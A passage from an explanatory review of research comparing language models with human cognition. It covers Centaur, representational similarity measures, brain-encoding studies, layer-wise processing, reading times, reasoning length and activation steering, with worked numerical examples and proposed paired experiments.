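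This applies better to the method than to the finished model, which does make predictions that could fail. In one study, participants had to guess the moves of other people or of an artificial agent in economic games. Centaur, like the human participants, did much better at guessing people's moves (64 per cent) than the agent's (35 per cent). It could have failed to show that difference, but Orr and colleagues doubt that such a failure would have taught anyone how people think.

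Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, tried to put a number on Centaur's resemblance to human cognition. For the two-step task, they calculated

plausibility = 0.5 × structure + 0.25 × generality + 0.25 × match with human performance

= 0.5 × 0.17 + 0.25 × 0.37 + 0.25 × 0.96 = 0.42

The structure score is low because they judged that Centaur met only one of four requirements, keeping information available between the two choices. It has no human-like memory limit, which is hard to dispute. They also judged that it doesn't learn step by step from feedback or work out a spaceship's value from where it usually flies.

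Those last two judgements are less secure, because they rest on Centaur's architecture and on its weights staying fixed during a session. A model with fixed weights can still change its predictions in response to feedback in the prompt. And a transformer can represent the state of an Othello board without being designed to, so Centaur might represent which spaceship leads where. Researchers could look for such a representation with probes and activation patching.

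Da Pelo and colleagues also asked whether ordinary language models could match Centaur without its special training. They gave five models a file about the task and estimated their scores, where lower is better, by asking for each choice 150 times. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.54 and the other four between 0.55 and 0.58, not far from Centaur's published 0.51. But the file listed the aliens that would give treasure on each trial, which participants could not know. When the researchers removed this information for two of the models, their scores rose to 0.67 and 0.69, close to the 0.69 expected from guessing between two options. The comparison therefore doesn't show that an ordinary model can match Centaur on equal terms.

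Binz and colleagues offered two kinds of evidence beyond choices, one of which was response times. People tend to respond more slowly when a decision is uncertain, and the uncertainty in Centaur's predictions tracked their response times more closely than the uncertainty in the cognitive models' predictions did. Da Pelo and colleagues reply that this uncertainty is calculated from the same probabilities Centaur gives to the choices, so it adds no evidence about the process behind those choices.

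The other evidence came from brain scans. Centaur's activations predicted brain activity better than Llama's did in 94 people doing the two-step task. In people reading sentences, the improvement was tiny, and not statistically significant in any single layer. Orr and colleagues point out that the method fits a separate regression for each person and brain region. It could succeed just because the brain and the model both carry information about the task.

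### A tool for finding theories

Centaur can be useful without being a theory. Namazova and colleagues compare the ideal simulator to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. Binz and colleagues themselves leave translating Centaur into a unified theory to future research, but they show on a small scale how Centaur might help.

In their example, people choose between two products that four experts have rated, and the experts are right 90, 80, 70 and 60 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, read the data and suggested that people count the positive ratings and follow the best expert only in a tie. The team then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule did not. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings but the support of a better expert. So the team mixed the two strategies:

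score = σ × (ratings weighted 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125) + (1 − σ) × (number of positive ratings)

Suppose experts 1 and 4 like product A, while experts 2, 3 and 4 like product B. B wins the count by 3 to 2, but A wins on weighted ratings by 1.125 to 0.875. For someone with σ = 0.9, the mixed rule favours A by 1.21 to 1.09. When fitted to each participant, this rule described people's choices about as well as Centaur did, and anyone can read it. The rule is a candidate explanation, and Centaur was useful for showing where the earlier rule went wrong.

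Live Science asked Centaur's developers about Liu and Ding's results but had received no response when it published. In September 2026, a group that includes several of the developers published a defence, *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026). They accept that Centaur departs from human behaviour in places, but argue that a search for theories can tolerate this because the simulator only has to be right about the differences between the theories being compared.

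To test this, they had language-model agents invent theories of how people choose between products, design experiments to separate them, and revise whichever theory did worse. Centaur made all the choices in these experiments in place of human participants. After 25 rounds, they tested the two surviving theories against ten experiments on real people. The better theory's predictions of how often people would choose a product were typically off by about 14 percentage points, compared with 33 and 40 for the two simple rules that the search started from. Theories from the same procedure with human participants were off by about 13 points, though the agents had developed those theories on the same ten experiments.

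This is good evidence that Centaur can help find theories that apply to people, at least for one kind of decision. But it was a favourable case. The task resembled one in Centaur's training data, participants got no feedback, and each choice was independent of the last, so the known problems with choice history could not arise. Running the same search with an ordinary language model instead would show how much Centaur's special training contributes. Jagadish and colleagues recommend switching to human participants once the rival theories make similar predictions or the experiments move away from Centaur's training data.

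## Do similar representations or processing stages show a shared mechanism?

Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with brain scans. Such a comparison has to relate thousands of model activations to thousands of scanner readings, and no activation corresponds to any particular reading. Comparing two language models is hard for the same reason, because a neuron in one has no counterpart in the other. Researchers either compare how the two systems arrange the same items by similarity, or fit a formula that predicts one system's numbers from the other's.

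### Comparing arrangements

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the distances between items. Suppose one system has two units and represents a cat as (0, 0), a dog as (0, 3) and a car as (4, 0). Another has a single unit, whose value is 2 for the cat, 0 for the dog and 10 for the car. We calculate the distance between each pair of items within each system:

| Pair | Two-unit system | One-unit system |
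|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 3 | 2 |
| Cat and car | 4 | 8 |
| Dog and car | 5 | 10 |

The RSA score is the correlation between the two columns, which is 0.96 here, or 1 if we use only the order of the distances. Matching order means little with three items, since a random order would match one time in six, so real studies use many more. The RSA score doesn't depend on how many units a system has, which unit carries which information, or the overall scale. The version based on order is also unaffected by uneven stretching, such as the car being relatively farther from the other items in the one-unit system.

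Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses products instead of distances. We first subtract the average position of the items from each item's vector. Then, for every pair of items i and j, including each item paired with itself, we multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add the products. This gives K_ij for one system and L_ij for the other. In its simplest form,

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²)

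which is 0.95 in the example. CKA ignores rotation, overall scale and the position of the whole arrangement. It also gives most weight to items far from the average, so it may barely register a disagreement about items near the middle.

Mutual nearest neighbours is a simpler measure. For each item, it lists the k closest items in each system and counts how many appear on both lists. It uses distances only to find these neighbours. In the example, agreement is perfect when k = 1.

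None of these measures captures how a system arrived at its arrangement or how the system uses it. For example, the Clock and Pizza networks both placed numbers on circles but, according to Zhong and colleagues, combined them differently.

### Do models converge on one representation?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a common statistical model of reality. Part of their evidence came from comparing language models with vision models. The better a language model was, the more its arrangement of captions resembled a vision model's arrangement of the matching pictures.

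*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that model size alone inflates representational similarity scores. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), one such score, is above zero even for two sets of random vectors, and this chance level rises roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions divided by the number of items. Larger models tend to have more dimensions and more layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so extra layers also raise the score expected by chance.

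To correct for both effects, the team shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, then repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles, they took the score that only about 5 per cent of the results exceeded as a threshold and calculated

calibrated score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

counting anything below the threshold as 0. With invented numbers, a score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.40 give only 0.17.

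Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models, using 1,024 captioned images. The correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA score fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between capability and the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the overall geometry.

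But that comparison changed two things at once. Nearest neighbours are local and ignore distances, while CKA covers all the items and depends on how far apart they are. You, Jang and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, using a measure that covers all the items but ignores distances. For each model, they found the shortest set of links that connects every item, then counted the links that two models had in common. (In the example, both systems link the cat to the dog and the cat to the car.) More capable models shared more links, even after calibration. When they also required shared links to have similar lengths, the trend flattened, and the same happened with nearest neighbours.

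More capable models therefore seem increasingly similar in which items they represent as related, but much less similar in how closely they relate them. Shared training data and similar objectives might be enough to produce this similarity. These studies also compared models only with one another, so they don't show that models converge on human representations.

### Predicting brain recordings

Most comparisons with brains fit a formula. *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (2026) follows a typical procedure, using recordings of seven people who listened to autobiographical stories in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow and oxygen. The researchers ran a language model on the same stories. For each voxel, a small block of brain tissue, they looked for the weights w that minimise

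Σ (measured response − w · h)² + λ × (sum of the squared weights)

Here h contains the model's activations for the words heard roughly two to eight seconds earlier, because blood flow responds slowly. The second term discourages large weights, which would tend to fit noise. They fitted the weights on nine stories, tested them on another, and scored them by the correlation between predicted and measured responses. They included only voxels with a noise ceiling above 0.4, where a perfect model could have scored above 0.4 despite the noise in the recordings.

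Such a regression can use anything in the activations that rises and falls with the brain signal, whether or not it has to do with understanding language. In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models on three sets of recordings. They reported that GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, accounted for all the explainable variation in one of them, and that models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted the brain better. They took this as evidence that prediction shapes how the brain understands language. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, tested simpler explanations on the same recordings:

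- Closeness in time. The 2021 study had put sentences from one passage into both the training and the test data. Brain activity changes slowly, so neighbouring sentences get similar readings whatever they mean. A model with no information about language, which merely gave similar codes to neighbouring moments, did about as well as GPT2-XL or better. When the team held out whole passages instead, that model's score fell to zero. GPT2-XL's score also fell, but stayed above it.
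- Position and word rate. These are where a word or sentence comes in its text, and how many words arrive per unit of time.
- Fixed word vectors. Each word gets the same vector in every context, so these vectors carry no information about how words combine.
- An untrained model. GPT2-XL with random weights had predicted the recordings surprisingly well, which some researchers credited to the transformer design.

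To measure how much of a model's success the simpler properties explain, they fitted regressions with and without the model and calculated

share explained = 1 − (R² of both together − R² of the simple properties) / R² of the model

In an invented example, the model alone has an R² of 0.10, the simple properties 0.08 and both together 0.095, so the simple properties account for 85 per cent of the model's score. For GPT2-XL, they accounted for over 85 per cent in the recordings of people reading passages, over 80 per cent for single sentences and nearly 100 per cent for stories. Position and word rate were enough to reach these shares for the sentences and stories, but the fixed word vectors were also needed for the passages. For the untrained model, position and word rate explained more than 98 per cent in every case. The link between predicting words and predicting brain recordings also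 disappeared among models that take context into account.

Hadidi and colleagues limit these conclusions to the three datasets, which have only five to ten participants each. Most studies of other recordings already hold out continuous stretches of text, and larger studies with longer stories often find that models that predict words better also predict brain activity better. Effects of position may also reflect comprehension, since activity at many recording sites builds up over a sentence as its meaning takes shape. *Independent-Component-Based Encoding Models of Brain Activity During Story Comprehension* (2026) reports that surprisal still modestly predicted activity in the brain's language network after the researchers removed the effect of word rate.

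Another approach is to change the similarity itself. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes fine-tuning that made a model's activations worse at predicting brain recordings. In one test with BERT, the predictions got significantly worse for six participants who had read a Harry Potter text, but the model's language-modelling ability did not differ significantly from that of a control model. If that holds more widely, some of the properties that make activations predict brain recordings aren't needed for predicting words.

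### Layers as stages of thought

Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, asked whether a transformer's layer-by-layer computation resembles the way people reach an answer over time. They studied 18 language models and two vision models in six domains: recalling capitals, recognising capitals, classifying animals, resisting gender stereotypes, judging logical arguments and identifying objects in distorted pictures.

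The capital of Illinois is Springfield, but Chicago comes to mind more easily. At each layer, the researchers used the logit lens to calculate

Δ = log p(Springfield) − log p(Chicago)

which is negative while the model favours Chicago. Suppose that Δ is −1, −2, 0.5 and 3 at four successive layers. The model leans towards Chicago by as much as 2 before it changes its answer, so its "change of mind" score is 2. Its "time to decision" is 3, because it favours Springfield from the third layer on.

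Both scores were generally higher for questions with a tempting wrong answer, but the change-of-mind score did not follow this pattern for gender stereotypes or logical arguments. A model with 13 billion weights first favoured the tempting cities and then the correct ones. The smallest GPT-2 favoured the tempting cities throughout, and a Llama model with 405 billion weights favoured the correct ones throughout. The two-stage pattern was strongest in medium-sized models, so it is not a general property of transformers.

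The team then compared measures of this kind with people's accuracy and response times, how often they pressed backspace while typing a capital, and how far their mouse strayed towards the wrong category for an animal. Adding measures of change across layers improved predictions of this behaviour over using the model's final probabilities alone. Hu, Lepori and Franke suggest that similar properties of a question may make it easy or hard for both models and people, which is a weaker claim than that they share a mechanism. For example, Chicago may appear in text more often than Springfield, which could slow both models and people, but in different ways. The team collected human data on capitals only for questions with a tempting wrong answer, so these data can't show whether people respond differently when there isn't one.

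### Reading times

Surprisal from larger models usually predicts people's reading times less well than surprisal from smaller ones, which suggested that large models process text less like people do. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) argue that this conclusion was skewed because earlier studies used only the final layer. They calculated surprisal at every layer of 21 models and measured how much it improved predictions of reading times based on word length, word frequency and the preceding words. Surprisal from the middle layers of large models improved the predictions as much as surprisal from small models, or more.

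The best layer depended on the task. When people pressed a key to reveal each word of a story, surprisal from layers 20 to 40 per cent of the way through the model improved the fit by 23.8 on the team's scale, and surprisal from the last fifth of the layers improved it by only 7.1. When people had to choose which of two words could continue the same stories, a slower task, the figures were 4.3 and 31.8. The team concludes that early layers match fast responses and late layers match slow ones, but some of its own results are exceptions. On another set of sentences, the later layers fitted the key-press times better. For one set of brain recordings, the first fifth of the layers fitted best with the logit lens, but the last fifth fitted best with the tuned lens, a trained version of the logit lens.

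In *Probing for Reading Times*, Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026) predicted reading times in five languages from whole activation vectors. In English, vectors from early layers predicted how long people first look at a word better than surprisal did, but not the total time they spend on it. In Greek, Hebrew, Russian and Turkish, surprisal and other single-number measures often predicted both times as well as the vectors did, or better.

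Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, point out that Kuribayashi and colleagues chose the best layer for each dataset and measured the fit on the same data. They tested instead whether it matters where in the network a word's surprisal changes. If s_i is the surprisal after layer i, and v_i is how far through the network that layer lies, from 0 to 1, the word's resolution depth is

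D = Σ v_i |s_i − s_(i−1)| / Σ |s_i − s_(i−1)|

Suppose a model has four layers, at depths 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. One word's surprisal falls from 10 to 4, 3, 3 and 2 across the layers, so most of the change comes early and D is 0.25. A second word's surprisal falls from 10 to 9, 9, 8 and 2, so D is 0.75. Both words end up equally surprising, but if layers resemble stages of reading, people should spend longer reading the second.

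Across ten models and about 82,000 words from eight sets of reading data, adding D improved predictions on held-out text, but only slightly. The gain was 0.26 thousandths of a nat per word, so the probability assigned to each reading time rose by about 0.03 per cent on average. Treating the eight datasets as a sample of all possible ones gave an average gain of 0.07 thousandths, which could easily be chance (p = 0.37). But in seven of the eight datasets, D did better than a version calculated with the layers in random order, and untrained networks showed no gain. The order of the layers therefore seems to carry some information about reading, but very little that surprisal and the other controls don't already provide.

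Mamba, which is built quite differently from GPT-2, can predict reading times about as well. It has no attention, and updates a memory of fixed size as each token arrives, using a calculated timestep that determines how much of the old memory to replace. *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* (Yamamoto, Isono and colleagues, 2026) found that the timesteps in Mamba's best layer accounted for 22 per cent of the variation in reading times for one set of stories, compared with 21 per cent for GPT-2's surprisal. In a smaller Mamba model, the timesteps stayed significant after the team controlled for surprisal and simpler properties, but raised the share explained only from about 53 to 54 per cent. If two such different designs fit the same reading times about equally well, the fit can't show which of them, if either, works as readers do.

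### Does longer reasoning mean more effort?

Another possible counterpart to response time is the length of a model's written reasoning. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025) compared the two. The published version of that paper covers seven tasks, according to *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026). The length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning correlated with people's response times at 0.57 on average for problems within a task, and at 0.97 across tasks. The higher figure is based on only seven task averages, and a correlation of 0.57 leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained.

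Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) varied how much a model reasoned in a published reply, *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, six of the tasks at several levels of reasoning, including none. Accuracy hardly changed in five of the six. The model also wrote about as many tokens when adding one-digit numbers as when adding two-digit numbers, although people take longer to add two-digit numbers. The researchers suggest that such models learned to write more about harder problems because the training examples for those problems were longer, and that the extra tokens may not help the model solve them.

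Hu and Wang tested the same model and a smaller one, and found that the low, medium and high settings produced nearly the same amount of reasoning on arithmetic. Comparing those settings therefore reveals little about what reasoning contributes. Removing the reasoning, as Vankov and colleagues also did, is a better test. But Hu and Wang's results make it harder to attribute the correlation to wordiness alone. On 168 arithmetic problems, the models used more tokens on average for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons, though not all the differences were statistically reliable. Carrying a digit clearly slowed people down when the numbers were written as numerals but not when they were written as words, and the larger model's token counts followed the same pattern.

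They also cite a study of models trained to imitate another model's written reasoning. The imitating models had an average correlation of 0.34 with people's response times, compared with 0.64 for the models they learned from. This weaker match is some evidence that imitation is not the whole explanation.

De Varda and colleagues replied to their critics that they were claiming a similarity in how models and people distribute effort, not in the algorithms they use. The evidence fits that claim reasonably well. Models and people both tend to put more effort into problems that need more steps, and many different algorithms would produce that pattern.

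### Manipulating "jealousy"

Correlations like these don't show whether the model uses the property. Shou and Guan (2026), in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, intervened on something named after a human emotion, jealousy of a more successful person. According to psychological theories, this jealousy depends mainly on the other person's superiority and on how relevant the area is to one's sense of self. For example, a keen violinist may envy a better violinist but not a better swimmer.

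The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro write 200 pairs of short scenes for each factor, with the two scenes in a pair differing only in that factor. They made similar pairs for jealousy itself and for the day of the week, Tuesday or Thursday, which should make no difference. For each property, they calculated a direction in the activations of eight models:

d = average activation for the "high" scenes − average activation for the "low" scenes

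Shou and Guan removed any overlap between the directions for superiority and relevance, then estimated how much each factor contributed to the jealousy direction. They also added or subtracted the factors' directions while the models judged how jealous a character was, and could shift the judgements up or down. They conclude that the models combine the two factors much as in the human theory, with superiority triggering jealousy and relevance multiplying it.

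This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it concerns judgements about a character's jealousy and doesn't show that a model is ever jealous. Models could also have learned the connection from the many descriptions of envy in their training text.

The day of the week is a weak control, because few explanations would predict that it matters. In the scenes with high superiority, the main character does badly while someone else excels, so the superiority direction might partly represent failure. A better control would be a direction for failing when nobody else succeeds. If adding that direction raised the jealousy judgements as much as adding the superiority direction, superiority would not be the explanation.

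The claim about multiplication also needs its own test. If a is the weight of superiority S and b the weight of relevance R, the two possibilities are

jealousy = aS + bR

jealousy = aSR

Raising relevance adds the same amount to the sum whether or not anyone is superior, but adds nothing to the product when nobody is. A weighted sum of directions can't by itself show that relevance multiplies superiority, so researchers would need to raise relevance at both high and low superiority. They would then need people's judgements of the same scenes, because a model could match a theory of human jealousy without matching people's judgements.

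### Intervening on both systems

Even a successful intervention on a model tests only the model. In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) sorted sparse-autoencoder features into 270 groups and gave each a function, such as detecting contradictions. Changing a group's activity tended to alter the model's output in line with that function. The groups also predicted activity in the human cortex better than ordinary activations did. But the link between the groups and the cortex is a correlation, and the team says it does not imply biological equivalence.

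To show that a model and people share an algorithm, researchers would have to find one algorithm that predicts the effects of interventions on both. They can't copy activations from one person's brain to another's, but they can limit someone's time, change the material, stimulate part of the brain or study patients with brain damage. Each kind of similarity suggests a different pair of experiments:

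| Similarity | Intervention on the model | Test with people |
|---|---|---|
| Distances between items | Move one item's activation towards another's and see whether the model confuses them | Train people to treat the same items as alike and see whether they make the same errors |
| Fit to a brain area | Remove the activations that predict the area, but keep word position and rate | See whether stimulation or damage there impairs the same ability |
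| Change across layers | Skip the late layers and see whether the tempting answer wins | Set a short deadline and see whether it wins on the same questions |
| Reading time | Delay the point at which a word's prediction settles, but keep its final probability | Make equally surprising words harder to settle on and see whether reading slows |
| Reasoning length | Cut the reasoning short on each problem | Limit people's time and see whether accuracy falls on the same problems |
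| Jealousy | Raise relevance at high and low superiority | Vary both factors in the scenes and see whether ratings change in the same way |

The deadline experiment may be the easiest to run. Skipping layers could damage the model in general, so the experiment should include questions that have no tempting answer. Errors on those questions should rise less than errors like answering "Chicago" instead of "Springfield". Some of the tempting cities should also be no more common in text than the correct ones. Otherwise, the model and the hurried person might both just be choosing the more familiar name.
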